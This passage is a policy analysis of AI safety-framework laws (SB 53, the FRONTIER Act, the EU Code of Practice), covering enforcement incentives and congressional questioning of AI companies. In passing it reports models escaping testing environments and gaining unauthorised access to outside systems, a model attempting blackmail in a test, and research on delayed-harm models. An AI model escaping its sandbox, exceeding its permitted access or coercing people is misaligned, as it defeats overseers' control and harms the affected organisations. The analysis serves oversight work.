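### Why a company might write a vague framework

All these laws punish a company for breaking its own framework, but the state laws do little about a weak framework. The more precisely a company describes its commitments, the easier it is to prove that it broke them. For example, a company that promises to hold a model back until a red team has spent 500 hours failing to get weapons advice breaks that promise if it releases the model after 400 hours. The Attorney General would struggle to prove any breach of a promise to use "appropriate safeguards".

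As a rough example, suppose a company has annual revenue of about $500 million, the minimum for SB 53 to treat it as large. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of its revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. Its new model would add 20 percent to sales, but the protections that its framework requires will take another three months. Waiting would cost $25 million in sales. Releasing the model anyway would cost at most $1 million for one violation, and the expected penalty is $200,000 if the Attorney General has a one-in-five chance of finding out and winning.

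These figures are invented and much simplified. The company would make some of the delayed sales later, and sales are not profit. A lawsuit would also damage its reputation, and a court might count several violations. But the cost of waiting is 125 times the expected penalty, so moderate corrections would not reverse the result. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty is less than its sales in one hour.

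A much larger penalty, on its own, makes vague wording more attractive. Suppose the company sees a 30 percent chance that it will one day want to break a precise promise. Under SB 53, making that promise costs it an average of $60,000 (30 percent of $200,000), which it would hardly notice. If the legislature raised the maximum penalty to $125 million, the expected penalty for a breach would match the $25 million cost of waiting, and the company would have a real reason to keep its word. But the promise would then cost an average of $7.5 million, which the company could avoid by promising "appropriate safeguards" instead.

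Fines alone currently give companies a weak reason to be vague. The prospect of a public lawsuit is probably a stronger reason, especially because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers false statements but not breaches of a company's framework. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of testing three days late and disclosed the delay. If that schedule had been part of a framework under SB 53, the delay would have been a violation. The Attorney General would be unlikely to sue over three days, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the company to stop publishing schedules.

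OpenAI keeps its more ambitious practices in a separate document from the one it wrote for regulators, which fits this pattern. This is weak evidence, since a company might also separate the two for convenience. SB 53 also still partly covers the voluntary document. Its ban on misleading statements applies to a company's management of catastrophic risk in general, so a company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could break the law.

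### Requiring specific content

A legislature can make vagueness itself a violation by listing what a framework must state, while leaving the company to choose the answers. A clause could read:

> For each threshold, the framework shall state the evaluation result at which the developer will treat the threshold as met, the mitigations it will then have in place, the activities it will delay until those mitigations are in place, and any circumstances in which it will not delay those activities.

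The clause requires companies to disclose every part of an if-then commitment but lets them decide what each part contains, so it is still a disclosure duty. A company could answer that it will delay nothing, but it would have to publish that answer under its own name. It could also choose a test result so extreme that no model would reach it, but experts could at least see the number and criticise it, which they can't do with a phrase like "appropriate safeguards".

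Someone must be able to reject an evasive answer. In California, that means a lawsuit arguing that the framework is not a "compliant document", which would be slow and uncertain when the law only requires the company to describe its approach. A regulator with rulemaking power could specify the form of an adequate answer and update it as testing improves. New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to do this under its broad powers. The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. If those requirements set the tripwires themselves, they would amount to a prescriptive mandate, so a legislature that wants only disclosure should say so in the law.

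Drafters should also check that the list of topics is complete. The FRONTIER Act's list, unlike SB 53's, has no separate item on applying mitigations, although later items refer to "such mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines a framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so a regulator could fill the gap. But the statute should name mitigations, because they are the "then" in an if-then commitment.

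### Audits

An audit provides a way to verify the company's statements, but its value depends on what the auditor checks. In the Illinois audit and the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a vague framework will pass easily. If audits raised the chance of a successful case from one in five to four in five, the expected penalty in the earlier example would rise only to $800,000, far below the $25 million cost of waiting. The company would also have a slightly stronger reason to avoid precise promises.

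Publicity might influence companies more than the fine. Under the federal bill, the auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the framework, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The company pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

The bill also requires the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". It assesses whether the company's framework, governance and mitigations are adequate, for models in internal use as well as released ones. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, argues that this deals with the threat while staying flexible, because the assessors' methods can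 change without a new law. An assessor could find a framework inadequate because it commits the company to nothing. The bill sets no fine for that finding, but the company would have to publish a summary of it.

The assessors would apply a loose standard, though. The bill treats mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure those benefits or that risk well, and an assessor who expected large enough benefits could approve almost any model. The company also chooses and pays its assessor, which rewards leniency. To counter this, the bill allows the Commerce Department to license only organisations independent of the AI industry. The department must also revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to have unacceptable protections, unless the organisation had warned of the problem and the company ignored it. But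 the bill also shields licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so it relies mainly on the threat of losing the licence to deter leniency.

An assessor's recommendations are not automatically binding. The company has 14 days to reply with the actions it has taken or plans to take, and the assessor then judges whether they are adequate. Regulations could specify when a correction becomes mandatory, but a legislature that wants companies to act on these assessments should specify this in the statute.

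Companies have objected to the cost and intrusion. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports criticism of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. The objection was stronger against that draft, which would have required all large developers to undergo audits twice a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The introduced bill requires twice-yearly assessments only for companies that can easily afford them.

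### Reasons for changes

A company that expects to break a commitment can rewrite it first. Under SB 53, it could loosen its framework on Monday, release a model under the looser version on Tuesday, and publish its justification within 30 days. It would have complied with the framework in force at each moment. The FRONTIER Act has the same 30-day rule for justifications.

Requiring a company to give reasons is still useful because it puts an explanation on record that must not be misleading. But the explanation doesn't have to convince anyone, and the company may give it after making the decision it is meant to justify.

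A legislature can fix the timing by letting changes that strengthen the framework take effect at once and delaying those that weaken it. A weakening change could take effect 30 days after the company publishes the new text and its reasons, and could exclude any model that had already reached the old tripwire. A company facing a real emergency could ask the regulator for an exception. The delay would also discourage last-minute rewriting, since a company that loosened its promise in order to release a model sooner would have to wait a month.

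The law also has to define a material change. SB 53 doesn't define the term, so the company is the first to judge whether a change is material. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a significant change, including one to how the company assesses or mitigates catastrophic risk, and directs the Under Secretary to set detailed criteria.

### Larger penalties

Once the law requires specific content, larger penalties become much safer to use, because a company can no longer escape them by writing less. In the earlier example, the Illinois maximum of $3 million for repeat violations would change little, but the federal penalty of up to $1 million a day could matter more. If the company released its model three months before the protections were ready, the maximum penalty would be about $90 million. With a one-in-five chance of losing in court, the expected penalty would be $18 million, less than the $25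 million cost of waiting. Audits might raise that chance to four in five. The expected penalty would then be $72 million, and waiting would be cheaper.

The result doesn't hold for the largest companies. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, three months of delay would cost $500 million under the same assumptions, more than five times the maximum penalty. A legislature could instead set the maximum as a percentage of revenue. At 5 percent, it would be $25 million for the smaller company and $500 million for the larger one. If enforcement were certain, the maximum penalty would then equal the cost of delay for both.

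An injunction, a court order to comply, may work better than either. The FRONTIER Act lets the federal Attorney General and participating state attorneys general seek one. A company of any size loses most of what it hoped to gain if a court orders it to suspend a release until the promised protections are ready. SB 53 offers injunctions to whistleblowers but provides only a monetary penalty when a company breaks its framework.

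Stronger remedies need some protection for honest mistakes. A legislature could extend the good-faith defence to minor breaches that a company promptly reports and corrects. Otherwise, companies would have good reason to promise publicly no more than the law requires.

### What a federal law would replace

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the introduced bill has no expiry date.

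Its sponsors want to avoid what Representative Scott Peters called a "fifty-state patchwork". Lawyers disagree about how much of a patchwork exists. Levi and colleagues use the same word for the growing set of state AI laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging for frontier developers. For safety frameworks, the second view seems closer to the truth. The three states' laws share most of their definitions, and a company could probably satisfy all three with one framework, one yearly audit and a policy of reporting incidents within 72 hours. The laws might be less consistent if all fifty states passed their own.

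Critics worry more that the law would be too weak. Roll Call quotes a safety group's objection that the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". States can improve on another state's weak law, but not on a weak federal law that overrides their own. The objection would be very hard to answer if Congress simply copied SB 53 and blocked the states from going further. The FRONTIER Act would improve on SB 53 because it is stronger on audits, incident reports and penalties, but Representative Suhas Subramanyan, one of its sponsors, called it "not perfect" and "only the first step".

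Two details could weaken the bill over time. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but may not lower it. As developers learn to train capable models with less computation, some dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and the law would not cover them. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition, in either direction. The June draft also included whistleblower protections, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes, but the introduced bill has none. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because whistleblowing is not among the subjects on which the bill overrides state law.

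The bill also gives companies at least a year after enactment to publish a framework, but sets no delay for overriding state law. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework requirement before the federal one applies. Congress could prevent this by having the override and the federal requirement take effect on the same day.

An expiry date on the federal block on state laws would also help. Illinois legislators passed the first audit requirement, and Obernolte and Trahan proposed an expanded federal version within weeks. Illinois could not have gone first if Congress had already blocked state laws permanently. Restoring the three-year limit would give companies a single standard for now and force Congress to look at the evidence before renewing the block.

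## Rewarding companies that adopt commitments

Penalties for breaking precise promises encourage companies to make vague ones. Rewards can encourage specific commitments if governments give them only to companies that make such commitments. One possible reward is an easier way to comply with an existing law, which the EU already offers. Another is protection from some lawsuits, which American legislators have proposed. Governments could also use their purchasing terms to reward companies with public contracts, without waiting for a new law.

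### What a company gets for signing the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws.

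The Act describes these duties broadly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one detailed way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but under Article 55(2) of the Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, a company can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU has an official technical standard. Companies that don't must show that they comply by "alternative adequate means".

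The reward for signing the Code is mostly less work and less uncertainty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must report its measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models.

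The legal benefit is limited, because following the Code helps a company show compliance, but only following an official standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission must also take a company's Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The article doesn't specify whether that should raise or lower the fine. A company could more easily argue for a smaller fine if it had kept most of its commitments than if it had ignored them.

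### What the safety chapter requires

The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks for something much closer to an if-then commitment than SB 53 does:

1. For each systemic risk, the company defines "risk tiers", the Code's name for tripwires. They must refer to the model's capabilities and be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
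2. The company describes the mitigations it would need at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.
3. Before release, it assesses the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must include a safety margin for weak testing, later gains in capability, and protections that fail.
4. If the risks are acceptable, it may proceed. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must first make them acceptable. That means holding back, restricting or recalling the model as necessary, adding protections, and repeating the assessment.

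The last step covers development and internal use as well as release, and has no exception based on what competitors do. A company could try to build such an exception into its definition of acceptable risk, but it would have to justify that definition in its framework.

The tiers can fill gaps in a company's voluntary policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found in July 2026 that Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks, having dropped the category from its policy in February. The Code requires tiers for cyberattacks, though it allows alternatives for some other risks. As a signatory, Anthropic must therefore give the AI Office a tripwire for cyberattacks, which its voluntary policy lacked.

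Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. Every update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. At least once a year, signatories must review whether they followed the framework and record each failure and why it happened. Before releasing a model, they must send a report that justifies the decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

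Companies give most of this information to the regulator, not the public. Under the Code, they are expected to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A government that copies the Code to encourage disclosure should reward only companies that publish their tiers and mitigations.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The safety chapter affects fewer of them, because it matters only for the most advanced models. The experts who led its drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's systemic-risk duties, and several of the signatories are small firms.

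xAI signed only the safety chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that decline to sign do without the legal certainty that signatories get, and xAI accepted that loss for transparency and copyright. Separate chapters were useful here. If the Commission had offered the Code only as a whole, a company that disliked the copyright rules might have rejected the safety commitments too.

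Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have signed nothing. The reward for signing was evidently too small to persuade them. The AI Act still applies to any of them that offers a sufficiently advanced model in the EU.

Signing the Code is also different from publishing a framework. Mistral signed the Code but is missing from METR's list of published frameworks, while Meta is on that list but did not sign. A policymaker would rank the two companies in opposite order depending on whether they counted only signatures or only public frameworks.

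### How enforcement has gone since August 2026

A simpler way to comply is little reward if nobody enforces the law. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now demand information, test models, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

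In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies the "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that some companies did not receive requests because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

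Leaving cooperative companies out of the first round rewards cooperation, but the Commission probably can't fine a company for a misleading answer in an informal meeting, as it can for an incorrect or misleading answer to a formal request. It could keep most of the benefit by sending cooperative companies a short formal request that covers only their tiers, test results and mitigations.

Signing did not protect companies from investigation after serious incidents. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report in *AI must remain under human direction*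 (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, so it does not cover a model that escapes during testing. The Code's safety chapter plainly covers development. If the lawyers are right, signatories have promised more than the Act requires, which is a reason to reward them. But the Commission might then be unable to fine a company for breaking that part of its promise.

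*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a further request the Commission had made to OpenAI and Anthropic by late November, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. A Commission spokesman had said in September that it could recall models in extreme cases. Companies do not yet know whether the Commission will order any action.

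### If a signatory's framework is weak

The Code leaves the most important judgement to the company, which defines its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable. Two signatories can therefore get the same benefit for different promises. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a model could meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks without triggering Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model is expected to cause. When thresholds are this hard to compare, according to the paper, a company with weak ones can claim to match its competitors, which puts pressure on them to loosen theirs.

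If the AI Office accepts a weak framework, the public may be worse off than if the company had never signed. The company would have official support for its claim that it complies, and the AI Office would ask it fewer questions. To prevent this, the AI Office needs enough experts to read each framework critically. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100.

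In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories similarly object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has some help from its confidential whistleblower channel and from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI by September.

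A company may withdraw its signature at any time, but the Act still applies, so the company would have to demonstrate compliance in a harder way. The Commission can respond to a weak or broken commitment with more requests, its own tests or a fine. Before ordering a company to act, it can usually hold a structured dialogue in which the company offers commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. This would be a good way to fix a vague framework, because the company proposes the wording but can no longer change it at will.

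Companies value the EU's reward, an easier way to comply with the law, because compliance is compulsory. An American state with a disclosure law could copy this approach by reducing routine reporting for companies whose frameworks specify the test result, mitigation and delay for every tripwire. Companies also value a federal override of state laws, but the FRONTIER Act would give it to all of them, including those with weak frameworks.

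### Protection from lawsuits

A company whose model contributes to a disaster may face lawsuits from the victims. Many of these cases would depend on whether the company took reasonable care, and developers can't be sure what a court would consider reasonable. A legislature can offer them more certainty in return for better commitments.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) suggested laws that shape which lawsuits people can bring over actual or imminent harm. These laws would give courts general guidance but leave the final judgement to them. He thought this suited a young field because legislatures struggle to revise detailed rules, while courts can consider the details of each case.

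A modest version would have courts treat a company's compliance with a specific, published framework as evidence of reasonable care. Victims could still argue that the framework was too weak. The rule would reward precise commitments, because a company that had promised only "appropriate safeguards" would have little evidence to offer. If a court found the company's protections inadequate, the company would lose the benefit in that case without a regulator having to act.

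As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year, and California enacted SB 53 instead. In Virginia, early versions of SB 384 would have created a licensing system for independent verifiers, but the version enacted in 2026 only directs a state commission to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

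The main danger of a certified defence is that it could come at victims' expense. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $2 billion disaster, and victims would have a 50 percent chance of winning in court. Extra protections would halve the risk of disaster and cost $6 million a year. The defence would cut the victims' chance of winning to 10 percent. The table shows yearly averages.

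| | No defence | Defence, strict certifier | Defence, lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from disasters | $20 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Compensation the company pays | $10 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Extra protections | None | $6 million | None |
| Total cost to the company | $10 million | $7 million | $2 million |
| Harm left uncompensated | $10 million | $9 million | $18 million |

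Without the defence, the company would not buy the protections, because they would save it only $5 million in compensation. With the defence and a strict certifier, it would buy them, and the average harm would fall by half. But the company would be even better off with a lenient certifier, while the risk would stay the same and victims would bear almost twice as much of the loss themselves. Letting companies choose their certifier would therefore reward leniency, as with the FRONTIER Act's assessors.

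These figures are invented, real courts are less predictable, and a company might be unable to pay. A catastrophe costing $100 billion would bankrupt most developers, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them less reason to prevent the worst outcomes, and a legal defence is worth less to them than the size of the harm suggests. The trade has more effect on harms that a company could survive.

A legislature that still wanted to offer the defence could limit it. The state could set the minimum tripwires and protections that a certifier must check, although that would bring the scheme close to a prescriptive mandate. The law could let victims overcome the defence by proving that the company knew its protections had failed. A company would lose the defence for any harm that occurred after the state revoked its certificate, and would lose it from the start if it had misled its certifier. The certificate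 should also lapse when the company releases a substantially different model or weakens its framework.

Legislators might get the same verification by requiring audits, without giving up victims' claims. Illinois has already made audits compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. A legal defence makes more sense where a legislature lacks the votes for a mandate, or wants companies to accept stricter checks than the law requires.

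### Government purchasing

A government that buys AI services can make a good framework a condition of sale. The company gets revenue and the reputation that comes with a public contract. In return, the contract could require the developer to:

- publish a framework that states the test result, mitigation and delay for each tripwire;
- confirm, for each new model it supplies, whether the model has reached a tripwire, and show the evidence to the agency or a safety institute;
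- give the agency 30 days' notice before weakening the framework, and let it leave the contract without charge if it objects;
- tell the agency about serious incidents as soon as it tells any regulator.

The contract terms have to cover the company that trained the model. Agencies often buy AI through a reseller or as part of another product, and a reseller has no tripwires of its own. The contract should therefore require the reseller to use only models whose developers meet the conditions. It should also exempt suppliers of small models, who would otherwise have to write a framework for risks their products can't pose.

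The US government has used its contracts in a similar way. An executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and politically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay to remove the system. The order doesn't deal with catastrophic risk or require if-then commitments, but officials could reuse its structure for contracts that do, including the time allowed to fix a breach and the rule that the vendor pays for removal.

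Purchasing conditions have less influence over large companies. A $5 million contract is 0.05 percent of a company's revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, and few companies would delay a major model to keep it. Agencies would have more influence if they adopted the same terms and bought together. The conditions might also raise prices or reduce the number of bidders, so taxpayers would bear some of the cost even if the framework proved worthless. A weak condition would let a company advertise that its safety commitments had satisfied a government buyer.

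An agency can in principle withdraw this reward quickly by ending the contract or declining to renew it, without first having to win a legal case, but it may hesitate if its staff depend on the model every day. Before signing, it should make sure it could move the work to another supplier, and test the switch at least once, because a company has little reason to fear losing the contract if it knows the agency can't leave.

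## Asking about tripwires in hearings and letters

A legislator without the votes to pass a new law or a budget for AI contracts can still ask a company where its tripwires are. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper suggests asking when the company will release the next version of its commitments and whether it is considering adding tests for a particular risk. He thought that asking would show companies that people were paying attention. Those questions suited 2024, when only a handful of organisations had published commitments. Companies now revise their frameworks so often that it is more useful to ask whether a model has reached a tripwire in the current version, and what the company did about it.

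### What each venue can do

At a congressional hearing, a company's representative answers in public, and anyone can later compare the answer with what the company did. A witness who knowingly lies to a committee commits a crime. But members usually get about five minutes each, and a practised witness can fill much of that with general remarks. Members can follow up with written questions after the hearing. The printed record of one recent U.S. House hearing on AI includes each witness's answers to such questions.

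Some committees can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that members of the minority party can't issue a subpoena, call a hearing or compel a witness. According to Gizmodo, the Speaker of the House can't issue a subpoena either, because that power belongs to committees.

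Any member can send a letter, which gives the company a deadline and leaves less room to misunderstand the question. If the member publishes it, readers can see which questions the company answered. How seriously a company takes the letter probably depends on what the sender could do next. In May, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and for documents going back to 2015 about conflicts of interest, citing its authority to investigate "any matter" at "any time". In August, state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve its records on the hacking of Hugging Face, because the company may have broken laws that many of them enforce.

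Neither letter was about tripwires, but both asked for records, and a legislator interested in tripwires could do the same. For example, the legislator could request the document recording the company's decision on whether its newest model had reached a threshold, with the date and the names of the people who decided. Requesting a dated record is better than asking the company to describe an old decision, because the company can't easily change the record to make itself look good.

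Legislators outside the United States have less power over American companies. British parliamentary committees can summon witnesses, but in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, repeatedly turned down one committee's invitations and suffered little more than bad publicity.

### What has come up in hearings

Tripwires came up in the Senate before any company had published a safety framework. In May 2023 Senator John Kennedy asked witnesses which rules they would introduce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability. He also proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. His proposal had most of the parts of an if-then commitment, and the government would enforce it.

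Altman later changed his position. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, which was mostly about competition with China, he said that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Stanciuc reports that in June 2026 he told Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring approvals. He may have had good reasons, and a senator can ask him about them because his earlier testimony is on record.

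In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic published its first safety policy two months later, though probably not because of the hearing, since a policy of that length takes time to write. But his forecast had a date, which a committee could have used to schedule its next hearing. In 2025, about when he had said the risk might arise, several companies added safeguards against this kind of misuse.

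Published test results let members of Congress ask more specific questions. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a House hearing on competition with China at which Jack Clark of Anthropic testified. One member opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix*. Another, Neal Dunn, asked about an Anthropic test in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and about a paper on models that behave normally for months before doing something harmful. Clark could have given a general answer about a film much more easily than about his own company's experiments.

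In November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Amodei about an espionage campaign. The committee wanted him to testify on 17 December about how Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). Anthropic had itself disclosed the campaign earlier that month, and the committee took many of its details from the company's report.

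The incidents of summer 2026, in which models from several companies escaped their testing environments, led to more demands for hearings. On 10 August, nineteen House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath and independent experts would also speak (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to know what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat, but they did not mention safety frameworks. A hearing on those three topics could easily end without anyone asking whether the models had crossed a tripwire before they escaped.

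A company has more reason to answer a senator's questions carefully when the senator is drafting a law that would affect it. At a Senate hearing on "rogue" AI agents on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for new regulation and a law making companies liable for attacks by their agents. This put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

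### Two earlier letters

In July 2024 five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They requested a full response by 13 August, according to CryptoSlate's *US lawmakers demand clarity on OpenAI safety practices in joint letter*. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI had made that promise in 2023 to a team working on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and had disbanded the team two months before the letter.

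Altman replied publicly that OpenAI would give at least 20 percent to safety work across the whole company. This covered a much broader category of work than the original promise, so OpenAI could keep the new promise while breaking the old one, even though the reply sounded like a yes. He also said the company was negotiating an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model, and OpenAI signed one that August. The talks had already started, so the letter deserves little credit for the agreement, though it may have led Altman to share the news sooner.

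In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had made its model Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March and published a safety report only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The two sides disagreed partly over what counts as a release, because Google had labelled the March version experimental. The Seoul text sets no deadline for safety reports, which makes such disputes possible. A letter about a broken promise should therefore state how the sender interprets the promise and ask whether the company agrees.

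### Twenty-three questions for OpenAI

Twenty-nine House members, led by Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Doris Matsui, sent OpenAI the most detailed letter so far on 10 August 2026. They gave the company two weeks to answer 23 questions about the Hugging Face incident and to release its logs. Two of the questions concern OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026).

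Question 11 is a good example to follow because OpenAI would have had to answer it with facts from its own records. It asks at what level OpenAI had classified the models involved, when, and who made the decision. It then asks which safeguards that classification required and whether they were in place before the test began.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and pointed Casar to a conference talk, a blog post and several technical reports. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed nine matters OpenAI had left unanswered, including the classification. In July, OpenAI had said it would go through the matter with two safety committees under the Preparedness Framework after completing its review of the incident. But question 11 was about decisions made before the incident, so OpenAI didn't need to wait for the review to answer it.

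Question 22 was about an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. Altman described it as the first model to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the framework, according to Fortune (2026). Casar and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not applied the framework's safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), on the grounds that the model could not act independently for long periods. They added that the company had acknowledged in the same month that it lacked robust tests for this ability. A watchdog group alleged that the release broke SB 53, but OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

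The background to question 22 was excellent, but the question was weaker. The members asked what steps OpenAI was taking to comply with its framework, which a company can answer with a list of activities. They could have asked whether OpenAI now accepted that its models had this ability and, if so, on what date the missing safeguards would be in place. Casar did not include question 22 in his list of unanswered questions.

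OpenAI did give some useful detail about monitoring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), the company is working towards automatic shutdown for severe problems, as it had already announced. For now, automated alerts go to staff, who pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Investigators could check this after an incident by comparing the times of the alert and the pause.

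Anthropic received a similar letter and answered on the day of the deadline. In his follow-up, Casar (2026) wrote that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. For example, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs but had not fully explained which models and period they covered, or whether its three known incidents were the only ones. It also had not addressed how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted boundaries in the past year.

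OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, so Casar then asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable runs until METR had finished an outside review. A company can't easily dismiss a precaution as impractical when its main competitor has already taken it. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full.

Some of his questions were unlikely to get a useful answer. He asked both companies to commit to guardrails that would *guarantee* no recurrence, and neither responded. No honest developer could promise that, so their silence reveals little. A letter with 23 questions, many with several parts, also lets a company answer the easy ones and still appear cooperative. The sender could mark four or five as priorities and ask for a separate answer to each.

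On 9 September, Democratic senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI seven more questions, due on 24 September. He asked when the company's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. This is a good way to find out whether an oversight body has any influence. But he didn't ask about OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which Astra had already met when it launched on 3 September. He could have asked which protections the threshold required, and whether they were all ready by the launch.

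Blumenthal and Casar also described the outside investigation of the incident differently. Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had given the investigators data on a single week. Casar wrote that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine events from 26 June to 13 July. Staff should check such details before sending a letter, because a company can use its reply to correct a question's premise instead of answering the question.

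### Sanders quotes the companies' own pledges

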